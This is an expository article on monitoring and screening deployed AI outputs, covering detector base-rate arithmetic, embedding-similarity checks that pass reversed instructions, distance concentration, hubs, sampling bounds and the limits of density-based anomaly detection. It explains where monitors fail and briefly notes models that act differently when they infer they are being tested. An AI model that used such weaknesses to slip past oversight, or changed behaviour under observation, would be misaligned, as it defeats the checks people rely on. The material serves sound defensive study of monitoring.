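# Monitoring and screening AI behaviour in very high-dimensional output spaces

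## What it means to screen or monitor an AI system's outputs

Screening and monitoring are ways of checking what an AI system produces once people have begun to use it. Screening means judging each output before it takes effect, and blocking some outputs or passing them to a person or a stronger checker. For example, a filter might withhold a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Monitoring means watching a stream of outputs, as they arrive or afterwards, for behaviour that needs a response. For example, an analyst or a program might search last week's conversations for bad medical advice.

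*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring more broadly, as any type of measurement of a system in working operation, which includes screening. The narrower sense is worth keeping because screening and monitoring fail in different ways. Screening requires an immediate decision, and an overly cautious screen blocks harmless answers. Monitoring allows time to compare many outputs, but it may detect a problem too late to prevent harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives the example of stolen data, which cannot be retrieved once it has left.

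Developers also test their systems before release, but those tests aren't enough on their own. Rao and colleagues point out that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and that controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use. Both problems stem from the number of different outputs a system could produce.

### The size of the output space

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, chosen from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (a round number, assumed for ease of arithmetic) and answers of exactly 500 tokens, which is about a page. There are 100,000 choices for each of 500 positions, so the number of possible answers is

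100,000^500 = (10^5)^500 = 10^2500.

A machine that checked a billion answers a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10^25. The inputs vary too. The average prompt and answer together came to more than 5,400 tokens by late 2025, up from under 2,000 two years earlier, according to *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models.

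Agents make the output space even larger. An agent, as Pramod and colleagues describe it, is a language model that software calls repeatedly. Each time, the model receives everything written so far and either writes a message or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. The software adds the tool's output to the record and calls the model again. The ordered record of one run is called a trajectory. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for agents to repair, *TokenCast* (2026) found that the median run took between 15 and 33 calls to the model and used between about 210,000 and 620,000 tokens, depending on the model and the software around it. A run also depends on files, web pages and sometimes other agents, which testers do not control in ordinary use.

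More of these runs now change something outside the conversation. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 published agent tools, found that tools that act directly, rather than read or reason, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The study measured use from download records, which do not show whether an agent called the tool.

### Possible outputs, likely outputs and represented outputs

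People who discuss this problem can mean any of three things by "the space", and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The output space is the set of all texts or action sequences a system could produce, whether or not it ever produces them. This set has 10^2500 members, nearly all of them gibberish.

The distribution of outputs gives the probability of each output when the system is in use, and it is very uneven. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this unevenness with the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step (formally, the exponential of the entropy per token). If the branching factor is B and the answer has N tokens, the distribution of answers has the same entropy as a uniform choice among B^N answers. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they studied, alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw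 text predictor into an assistant, cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall as steeply as from 12 to 1.2.

If B stays at 1.2 for 500 tokens, a single prompt has 1.2^500, or about 4 × 10^39, effective answers. This is tiny compared with 10^2500 but still far too many to read, although many will differ only in wording. The measurement also describes only the bulk of the distribution, because the experiments mostly kept just the most likely tokens at each step, those making up 90% of the probability. Rare faults may well involve the tokens that were discarded.

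To compare two texts by machine, engineers usually pass each through a trained model that encodes it as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector is the text's representation, or its embedding when the purpose is comparison, and the space of possible vectors is the representation space. Software then measures how close the two vectors are, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The encoder's builders choose how many numbers the vector contains, and that choice is unrelated to the 500 positions in the answer. Two answers that differ in the output space can have nearly identical representations.

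Confusing the size of the output space with the distribution of outputs leads to bad arguments about how hard checking is. A system will never produce most of the outputs in an astronomically large space, so size alone does not prove that checking is hopeless. Checking can still be hard when the distribution is concentrated, because an output with a chance of one in 100,000 will turn up daily in a busy service.

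### Covering, sampling and flagging

One strategy is to cover the space with tests. The tester lists a set of situations, runs the system in each, and checks whether it behaves acceptably in them. Coverage is the share of the listed situations that the tests reach, so it depends entirely on how someone drew up the list. For example, a tester might list 200 topics in 20 languages and write one test for each of the 4,000 combinations. These tests cover the whole list but may not include any long conversations, so they could miss a problem that starts at the fortieth message.

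*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, criticises conventional test suites on three grounds. The suites can be too narrow, they use prompts chosen for being difficult, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. The researchers still want to keep these suites for stress-testing, which examines situations that hardly ever arise.

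A second approach is to sample outputs at random from the stream, examine them, and estimate the prevalence of a behaviour, which is the fraction of outputs in the stream that show it. Williams and colleagues apply this idea before release. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The test situations then come from users rather than a tester's imagination, and coverage depends largely on drawing enough conversations and having an auditing method sensitive enough to find the fault in them.

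Sampling saves labour, which is why network security turned to it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention the practice of logging one data packet in every thousand. But sampling is a poor way to catch individual rare events. If a service sends ten million answers a day and 100 of them are bad, reviewers who read a random one in a thousand would read 10,000 answers a day and see a bad one about every ten days on average.

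The remaining strategy, anomaly detection, is to flag whatever looks unusual. It needs reference data that represent normal behaviour but no examples of the fault sought. Computer security has used the method for decades. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) contrasts it with signature detection, in which the defender decides in advance what bad behaviour looks like and searches for that. Signature detection misses attacks nobody has described. Anomaly detection may find them, but an attacker may gradually train the system to treat his activities as normal. It may also flag a harmless request for a limerick in Latin because it is unusual, yet miss a wrong drug dose given in fluent, routine prose.

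In practice, operators mix these approaches, most of which need a detector at some point. Pramod and colleagues usefully separate an automated monitor into three parts: how much of the trajectory it receives, which steps it checks, and how it scores suspicion. The operator then sets a threshold score above which the monitor raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also disturbs more people.

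### The arithmetic of rare faults

Two numbers describe how a detector behaves at a given threshold. Its sensitivity is the fraction of bad outputs that it flags. (Many papers call this recall; *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors built on language models, reports the complement, the miss rate.) Its false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless outputs that it flags. Neither number tells the person reading the alarms what she most wants to know, which is how many of them are real. That is precision, the fraction of flagged outputs that are bad, and it depends on prevalence as well. Writing s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and p for prevalence,

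precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

Suppose a service produces ten million outputs a day and one in 100,000 is bad, which makes 100 bad outputs a day. That rate is plausible, since Williams and colleagues plot rates of misbehaviour from 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns of conversation. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 95 of the 100 bad outputs, but it would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,900, producing about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

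| False-positive rate | Bad outputs caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to about the prevalence. Raising sensitivity hardly helps, because catching every bad output would add only five detections a day and barely change precision. The table also understates the problem because it holds sensitivity at 95% throughout, whereas raising the threshold to reduce false alarms normally makes the detector miss more bad outputs.

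Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions. He assumed a small installation that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even if the detector missed nothing, its false-alarm rate would have to be around one in 100,000 for 66% of alarms to be genuine. If it detected only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms would still be genuine, so the share of genuine alarms depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. He worried less about the labour of checking alarms than that the person checking them would soon learn to ignore them.

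Benchmark scores today can mislead readers in the same way, because benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of faults than real traffic does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a detector of failed agent runs, on a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed. The paper's fused detector finds 63% of failures when set to a 10% false-positive rate. At those rates, about 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and about 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

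Low false-positive rates are also hard to establish. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, found no false alarms in three of its six harm categories. But each category had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of texts were harmful, only one flag in five would be correct.

The prevalence in the formula also varies by type of failure. OpenAI reports rates that span four orders of magnitude across failure categories, so a detector that works well enough for one type can be useless for another in the same traffic.

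### Why size and distance cause trouble

Nobody can enumerate the output space, so every check depends on which outputs are examined and on some reason to think the others resemble them. A tester who tries one request for dangerous advice hopes that the result holds for rephrasings of it. Anomaly detection is based on the assumption that outputs close to known good ones are good. Both depend on a notion of similarity, which in automated systems is often distance in a representation.

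Two outputs can be close together in a representation and still differ in ways that matter. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that the sentences "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have high cosine similarity, because encoders learn the meaning of words from the contexts they appear in. Negation can even raise the score. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding, identical except for the words "very well", score 0.96, and the score rises to 0.98 after one of them is negated.

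Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working software check designed to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. The check flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The score tracked wording more than meaning, and reversing an instruction often takes one word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them.

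This small preprint by a single author used ten pairs of texts in each condition. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder set-ups separated them fairly well (0.79 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so the study does not show that embeddings cannot capture meaning. The checks failed when they applied one fixed cutoff to texts of mixed kinds, which is how they usually run. In many dimensions, the distances between random points also tend to become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration, which can make these checks harder.

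### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as that samples are independent or that coordinates vary separately, but a given stream of text often doesn't meet those assumptions. Measuring how distances behave in a trained encoder can fill some of that gap, though the results may not hold for other encoders.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows which outputs are bad, usually because she put them there, so she can measure sensitivity directly. However, the faults and their prevalence are artificial. Studies of recorded use have a realistic prevalence of faults, but the researcher doesn't know in advance which outputs are bad. Williams and colleagues used another model to label misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and their data excluded business accounts, programming agents and any conversation with an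 attached file. Reports from live systems come closest to an operator's situation because they involve real volumes and real reviewers. But most come from the companies that run the systems, which choose what to publish, and they omit any fault that no detector flagged and no user reported.

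## What mathematics says about distance and volume in many dimensions

A text's embedding is a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. For text encoders, d is commonly several hundred or a few thousand. People form their intuitions about distance and volume in three dimensions, and some of those intuitions are false when d is large. A monitor that relies on them can fail even if its code is correct.

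Euclidean distance, the usual distance between two points, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. If both points are vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, so ranking from smallest to largest distance gives the same order as ranking from highest to lowest cosine similarity. Several calculations below use standard Gaussian points, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These points make the calculations easy and show how distance behaves when data have no structure, though no encoder produces them.

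### Covering a space with test cases

Suppose a tester lets each test count for every situation within some distance e of it. The covering number is the smallest number of tests that then account for a whole region. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions,

(1/e)^d ≤ covering number ≤ (1 + 2/e)^d.

Both bounds come from comparing volumes. A ball of radius e has e^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so N small balls can cover the large one only if N·e^d is at least 1. The upper bound comes from placing points in the large ball one at a time, each more than e from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point in the large ball is then within e of a chosen point, because otherwise another would fit. Balls of radius e/2 around the chosen points do not overlap and all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + e/2, so the volume of that ball limits how many chosen points there can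 be.

With e = 1/2, the covering number (the fewest balls of radius e needed to cover a ball of radius 1) lies between 4 and 25 in two dimensions, and between 1,024 and about ten million in ten. In 100 dimensions it is at least 10^30, so a million tests, each covering one ball of radius 1/2, would cover less than 10^-24 of the volume. Even a ball of radius 0.9 has less than 0.003% of the volume of a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, so covering still takes at least about 38,000 of them. In 300 dimensions it takes at least 5 × 10^13.

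The volume argument also applies to a grid of test cases. A tester who describes situations by 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations to try. Even under the generous assumption that each test counts for every combination that differs from it in up to ten features, covering them all would take more than 6 × 10^16 tests. Combinatorial test designs need far fewer because they require only that every pair or triple of settings occur together in some test.

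These bounds assume that the tester wants to reach every point and that the region extends in all d directions. If the situations all lie on a flat five-dimensional slice through the middle of the ball, the number of balls of radius 1/2 needed to cover them is between 32 and 3,125, whether d is 100 or 10,000. A tester may also care only about the places where outputs are likely to fall. But covering also requires the system to behave alike throughout each ball. If changing one word can turn a safe answer into an unsafe one, e has to be small, and more balls are needed.

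### Distances that are nearly equal

The difference between two independent standard Gaussian points has variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance in d dimensions averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). Taking the square root shrinks the variation, so the distance itself is about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 whatever d is. This clustering of distances around a typical value is called distance concentration. In 300 dimensions, two random points are about 24.5 apart, and nearly all pairs are between 22 and 27 apart.

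A monitor that measures how far an output lies from its reference data has to find faults against that background. The last column below shows how much the typical distance increases when one of the two points moves by 5 in a single coordinate.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Standard deviation as a share of it | Increase from a shift of 5 in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | about 40% | 3.1 |
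| 20 | 6.3 | 16% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 7% | 0.9 |
| 300 | 24.5 | 4% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 2% | 0.3 |

A value five standard deviations out in one coordinate is obvious to anyone who checks that coordinate. It also shows in the distance between points in three dimensions, but in 300 it adds only half the ordinary variation between pairs. Small shifts in many coordinates become easier to detect with more dimensions. Moving a point by 1 in every coordinate adds about half a standard deviation to the distance in three dimensions, but in 300 it raises the typical distance from 24.5 to 30. So plain distance suits faults that change many features a little, but it can miss a fault that changes one feature a lot.

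Gaussian points are a special case of a theorem that Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved for databases. Someone draws n data points independently from one distribution and draws a query point independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let Dmin and Dmax be the smallest and largest of the n distances. If, for some p > 0,

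Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])² → 0 as d grows,

then for every ε > 0 the probability that Dmax ≤ (1 + ε)·Dmin approaches 1. In other words, the relative contrast, (Dmax − Dmin)/Dmin, vanishes. The proof is short. Dividing D^p by its average gives a quantity with mean 1 and a variance that shrinks to nothing, so it converges to 1. All n distances do this together, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest also converges to 1. For Gaussian points with p = 2, the expression is 8d/(2d)², or 2/d, and the condition holds.

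The condition can hold even when coordinates are correlated. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate is correlated with every other and each new one varies more than the last. They also simulated a million points. With independent uniform coordinates in one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, it was only four times as far. The results for the correlated points were almost identical.

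The theorem describes a limit, so an operator can't use it to work out how severe the effect is at d = 768. It also keeps n fixed while d grows, so it doesn't cover a reference collection that grows exponentially with d. The paper also reports a test on about 13,500 real images, each described by 64 numbers. For 15% of queries, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. The paper describes nearest neighbours in this collection as "perhaps" meaningful.

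### What prevents concentration

Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, that if the relative contrast vanishes, the ratio in Beyer's condition must also go to zero, provided the sample is large enough for the average of D^p to lie between its smallest and largest observed values. This ratio, which they call the relative variance, is therefore useful to measure, because distances keep their contrast where it stays above zero as dimensions are added.

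It stays above zero when a few underlying causes drive many coordinates at once. Points scattered over a flat sheet in a 1,000-dimensional space each have 1,000 coordinates, but two numbers determine all 1,000, and the distances between points vary as much as they do on any sheet of paper. The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally, which is two here. Concentration depends on how many directions of variation contribute to the distance, and adding coordinates does not by itself add directions. Beyer and colleagues also simulated this case, and the ratio of farthest to nearest distance stayed close to its value in one or two dimensions.

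Real measurements contain noise that varies separately in every coordinate, so Durrant and Kabán studied models in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus independent noise. In one of their examples, a single factor is distributed evenly between 0 and 2. If the factor has a weight of 1 in every coordinate and the noise has variance 1, their formula gives a relative variance of about 0.26 for the squared distance from the origin, however many coordinates there are. If only 1% of the coordinates carry the factor and the rest are pure noise, the relative variance falls to about 0.00014. To keep it from shrinking towards zero as coordinates are added, the factor must contribute to a fixed share of them, so adding features unrelated to the fault makes a distance monitor worse.

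They also argue that having many hidden factors does not by itself cause concentration. In their simulation, distances kept their contrast even with up to 1,000 factors. But the weights were all positive, so the factors largely added up along one direction, which makes the example less of an exception than it seems. When independent factors acted along perpendicular directions, concentration returned as the number of factors grew.

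Distances also keep their contrast when the data form clusters, and here their narrow spread helps. Suppose reference outputs form two Gaussian clusters in 300 dimensions with centres 20 apart. Two typical members of the same cluster are 24.5 apart, which is farther than the distance between the centres. Points from different clusters are about √(600 + 400) = 31.6 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1.2, so distance separates the clusters almost perfectly. Within one cluster, all the other members are still about equally far from any given point, so the identity of the nearest one means little. Beyer and colleagues add that the query has to fall inside a cluster. If it falls outside all of them, their theorem applies to the choice of nearest cluster instead.

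A monitor may therefore be able to recognise that a new fault is far from everything known, even though the label of the nearest known cluster is close to arbitrary. Flagging the output for a person is better justified than automatically filing it under the nearest known type of misuse.

Early evidence that text is the easier sort of data comes from Durrant and Kabán's comparison of gene measurements with documents, represented by word counts. In a cancer data set with 9,857 measurements per sample, the squared distances from any sample to half of the others were at most 1.67 times the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. Distances between documents, which had up to 13,649 dimensions, one for each word, were much more spread out. The comparison is loose because larger collections give each point closer neighbours, and the gene sets held 25 to 72 samples while the largest document collection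 held 1,740. Word counts also differ from the embeddings that current monitors use.

### Why the most probable point never appears

In many dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian lie far from the centre, even though the density (the probability per unit of volume around a point) is highest there. The density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the centre. In d dimensions, r² is the sum of d squared coordinates that average 1 each, so r is about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In 300 dimensions, nearly every sample lies in a thin shell about 17.3 from the centre, and the chance that a sample falls within half that radius is below 10^-41.

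In a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, the density at the centre is about e^(d/2) times higher than at radius √d, near which almost all samples fall. For d = 300, that is a factor of about 10^65. Few samples fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. The volume at radius r grows as r^(d−1), and the probability of finding a sample at that radius is proportional to the density multiplied by this volume. The product peaks near √d. Mathematicians call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set, and here it excludes the point of highest density.

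The same effect occurs in text, where it can be shown without geometry. Suppose a language model gives its most likely token a 90% chance at each of 500 steps, independently of the other steps. The single most probable answer uses the most likely token every time, and its probability is 0.9^500, or about 10^-23, so it will practically never appear. A typical answer uses a different token at about 50 steps, though each such answer is far less probable than the one that always uses the most likely token. The effect depends on how much uncertainty accumulates over the whole answer. If the answer has only five tokens, the most probable one appears 59% of the time.

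A monitor that flags only low-density outputs would therefore rate the point at the centre as the most normal output possible, although the reference process never produces anything like it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) uses this Gaussian example to explain why image models can assign foreign images a higher density than the images they learned from. The natural correction is to flag outputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density, which amounts to checking whether an output lies in the typical set.

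This correction still misses some outliers, because density reduces an output to one number, and many strange outputs have the same density as normal ones. For example, a pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2, repeated 150 times, gives a 300-dimensional point exactly √300 from the centre. Its Gaussian density is ordinary, so it passes a density check, although anyone who read the list would see at once that it repeats. Wang and colleagues give this kind of sequence as an example of an outlier that a typicality test cannot detect.

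The typical set is also hard to identify outside simple cases. The shell appears because many independent contributions average out. Wang and colleagues know of similar guarantees only for log-concave distributions (roughly, those with a single peak and no heavy tails) and stationary ergodic processes (sequences whose statistics stay the same over time and can be estimated from a single long run). A stream of chatbot answers on unrelated subjects fits neither description. An operator can still measure the usual range of log-probabilities and flag anything outside it, but can no longer use the theorem to calculate that range or show that it will be narrow.

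### Nearly perpendicular directions

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If both are represented by vectors of length 1 and the first axis points along one of them, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, by symmetry, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.06 in 300.

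A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it has room for billions that are nearly perpendicular, with all cosines between −0.3 and 0.3. An encoder can therefore keep many unrelated subjects apart. Similarities that look small can also be meaningful, since a cosine of 0.3 in 300 dimensions is more than five standard deviations from the average of zero for random directions.

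Suppose a fault moves outputs along an unknown direction, and a monitor measures movement along a single direction chosen without any knowledge of the fault. In d dimensions, the monitor registers on average (in root mean square) 1/√d of the movement, or about 6% in 300 dimensions. Random spot checks of single directions would mostly find nothing, so a monitor of this kind needs examples of the fault or a good theory of what it looks like.

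The calculation assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction from the origin. Unrelated items have a higher cosine if all the vectors share a common component. For example, if every vector is the sum of one fixed vector and a random one of about equal length, two unrelated items have a cosine of about 0.5, because the fixed vector accounts for about half of each item's squared length. A cutoff of 0.60, like the one in Frias's audit, would be extremely strict for vectors centred on the origin, but here it is only a little above the typical cosine for unrelated items. Subtracting the average vector first corrects for this, if the reference data give a good estimate of that average.

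### Hubs

Many search and anomaly-detection methods use an item's k nearest neighbours. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, write N_k(x) for the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, because every point has k nearest neighbours. A hub is a point whose N_k is far above that average, and an antihub is among the k nearest neighbours of few other points or none.

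In low dimensions, the counts stay close to k. Their skewness is 0 when the distribution is symmetrical and grows as a long tail of large values appears. In an experiment with 10,000 Gaussian points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.118 in three dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. In 100 dimensions, some points appeared in several hundred lists.

Hubs arise from small differences in distance to the centre. Gaussian points lie about √d from the centre, but some are one or two standard deviations closer, and these are also closer, on average, to all the other points. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, once d is large enough, this advantage grows with dimension for Gaussian data. In 300 dimensions, a point two standard deviations closer to the centre than usual has an average distance to the others of about 23.5 instead of 24.5. Distances vary so little that this difference of 1 covers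 much of the gap between a typical distance and a nearest-neighbour distance. By a rough calculation for 10,000 points, the closer point appears in about 40 of the other points' lists of five nearest neighbours, while a point at the usual distance from the centre appears, on average, in fewer than one. In three dimensions, being near the centre gives no such advantage, because points near the edge have other edge points close by.

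The theorem assumes a Gaussian distribution, which has one peak, but real data usually form clusters. In the 50 real data sets examined, hubs tended to lie near cluster centres. The highest skewness, 8.8, was in a collection of 2,000 film reviews represented by word counts, so hubs also occur in text.

A monitor might give each new output the label of the nearest example in a labelled library. If one hub in the library has the wrong label, the monitor can mislabel hundreds of outputs. A carefully written example of a dangerous answer may be an antihub, which never matches any output. Counting how often each example matches will reveal both problems, which don't show up in the monitor's average error rate.

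Hubs also make outliers harder to define. Antihubs are far from everything, so a detector that scores outputs by the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour flags them. Hubs are unusual too, since few points lie so close to a centre, but the same detector gives them the lowest scores. A bland output that lies between many kinds of normal answer and belongs to none could therefore pass. The paper states that hubs do not occur when a point's neighbours are all the points within a fixed radius. That rule makes the relation mutual, but in Gaussian data a central point will still have more neighbours within the radius than one farther out.

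### When the data are not random points

Texts have structure that Gaussian noise lacks, and this helps distances between them stay informative. Radovanović and colleagues tested the effect of structure by shuffling the values within each column of their data sets, which preserves each feature's distribution but destroys the links between features. One set described handwritten numerals by 216 measurements, but its estimated intrinsic dimension was only about 8.5. Shuffling raised the skewness of its neighbour counts from 0.8 to 5.5. Across all 50 sets, skewness correlated more strongly with estimated intrinsic dimension (0.80) than with the number of features (0.62). The number of entries in a vector is therefore a poor guide to how badly distances will behave, and distances between embeddings can be useful even when each embedding has 3,000 numbers.

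Intrinsic dimension is harder to estimate than its definition suggests. A common method is to count a point's neighbours within a given radius. If doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2^k, the dimension is about k, but this estimate can depend on the radius. Beyer and colleagues point out that the corners of a cube in d dimensions are isolated points, so their dimension is zero at a fine enough scale, yet random corners are among the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search. They also tried to estimate the dimension of two real data sets and failed, because cutting each axis in two already left most points alone in their cells.

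Coverage still takes many tests when the intrinsic dimension is low. If outputs vary in only 20 directions, covering a ball takes at least a million tests with e = 1/2 and at least 10^20 with e = 0.1. Both numbers are far smaller than they would be in 300 dimensions, but only the first is feasible. In practice, real outputs fill such a region unevenly, so a tester can concentrate on the parts in use, although an attacker has no reason to stay in them.

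Structure in the data also does not ensure that distance measures the relevant property. Even in a space with an intrinsic dimension of two, a distance-based screen would let through reversed instructions like those in Frias's audit if neither direction corresponded to what an instruction permits. Better contrast between distances only makes the ranking of neighbours more stable, and a dangerous sentence can still rank first.

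An estimate of intrinsic dimension describes the outputs already collected, but a fault absent from those reference data may shift outputs in a direction in which they hardly vary. A monitor that scales each direction by its usual variation can detect such a fault easily, because even a small shift is large relative to that variation. Plain Euclidean distance does not scale directions this way, so ordinary differences between outputs may hide the shift. However, scaling requires a good estimate of the variation in every direction, and small errors in that estimate distort the result most in the directions that hardly vary.

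## What can be proved about sampling and anomaly detection

Counting bad outputs in a random sample avoids the problems with distance, because nobody has to decide how similar two outputs are. A judge labels each sampled output good or bad, and the calculation doesn't use the number of dimensions or possible texts.

### What a clean sample guarantees

Suppose a fraction p of the outputs in a stream are bad, and reviewers draw n outputs at random and find no bad ones. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which is 5% when p is about 3/n and lower when p is larger. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If they find one bad output, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

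A clean sample of 300,000 outputs puts the failure rate below one in 100,000, but a service that produces ten million outputs a day could still have 100 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, reviewers would need a clean sample of 30 million, which is three full days of traffic. That is a lot to review, but far less than the 10^30 tests that covering a 100-dimensional ball can take. Sampling needs fewer tests because it only bounds how often failures occur and doesn't show where they are. If 1% of the traffic is in Welsh, the sample of 300,000 holds only about 3,000 Welsh outputs, and their failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

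The guarantee holds only if the sample comes from the same distribution as the outputs the operator cares about. A new model version or a new group of users breaks this condition. An attacker breaks it on purpose, because once he has a prompt that works, he will use it every time, however rare it was in the sample.

The bound also depends on a reliable judge. If the judge recognises only a fraction s of bad outputs, a clean sample shows that s·p is below 3/n, so p could be as high as 3/(s·n). A judge who misses half the failures doubles the bound in the example to 200 a day, and if the judge cannot recognise some type of failure, the sample provides no bound on it. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would also flag about 30 of 300,000 harmless outputs, so someone has to recheck the flagged outputs before calling the sample clean.

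By the same arithmetic, a reviewer needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) treats a version of this as a barrier to safety, because learning about a one-in-a-million disaster takes millions of independent samples. For text outputs the barrier is modest, since a service with ten million outputs a day produces three million in about seven hours. Yao's worry is more convincing for harm outside the conversation, where each observed event is a real accident.

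### Kinds of behaviour nobody has seen yet

Reviewers can also use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much of the system's behaviour their sample has missed. If n outputs include N₁ kinds of behaviour that occur exactly once, the probability that the next output shows a kind not yet seen is about N₁/n.

To see why, we can remove each output from the sample in turn and check whether its kind appears among the others. The kind is missing exactly when it occurred once, so the fraction of outputs that would have been new is N₁/n. If the draws are independent, this fraction equals, on average, the chance that the nth output shows a kind absent from the first n − 1, for any distribution.

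Suppose reviewers sort 10,000 answers by kind and find 50 kinds that occur only once. Then about 0.5% of the stream belongs to kinds they have not seen, which is about 50,000 outputs a day if the system produces ten million. Because this estimate is based on only 50 kinds, it could easily be off by a third. It also doesn't show whether the outputs of unseen kinds are harmful, or whether they belong to ten kinds or 50,000. Extrapolating to the number of new kinds a much larger sample would reveal requires further assumptions.

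The estimate depends on how the reviewers define a kind. If they treat every distinct text as its own kind, nearly all kinds occur once and the estimate is close to 100%. If they use only two kinds, "polite" and "rude", the estimate soon drops to zero. The theorem holds in both cases, but neither estimate is much use to an operator.

### Why density does not define an anomaly

Since random samples catch individual faults so slowly, operators also want a detector that picks out suspicious outputs. A rule to flag whatever is improbable doesn't determine which outputs to flag. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a detector that flags 5% of values could flag those beyond 1.96 in either direction or those within 0.063 of zero. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability.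 Most methods choose among these regions by density, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that density is an unreliable basis for the choice even when it is known exactly.

A one-dimensional example is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose one number x between 0 and 1 describes each output, and its density is exactly 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so the detector regards 0.1 as the stranger value. Now record z = x² instead. This loses no information, because anyone can recover x by taking the square root. But it spreads some values apart and pushes others together, which changes their density. For an invertible change of variable z = f(x),

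density of z = density of x / |f′(x)| = 2x / 2x = 1.

All the values are now equally dense, so a density threshold cannot separate them. Checking whether an output has a typical density doesn't help either, since every output has the same one. If we record x⁴ instead, the density becomes 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and about 0.6 at x = 0.9, so the original ranking is reversed. The detector had the true density in all three cases, so more data would not have helped.

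The same construction works in many dimensions, one coordinate at a time, as long as the density is positive throughout a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Le Lan and Dinh also show how to build a change of variable that gives each point any chosen density.

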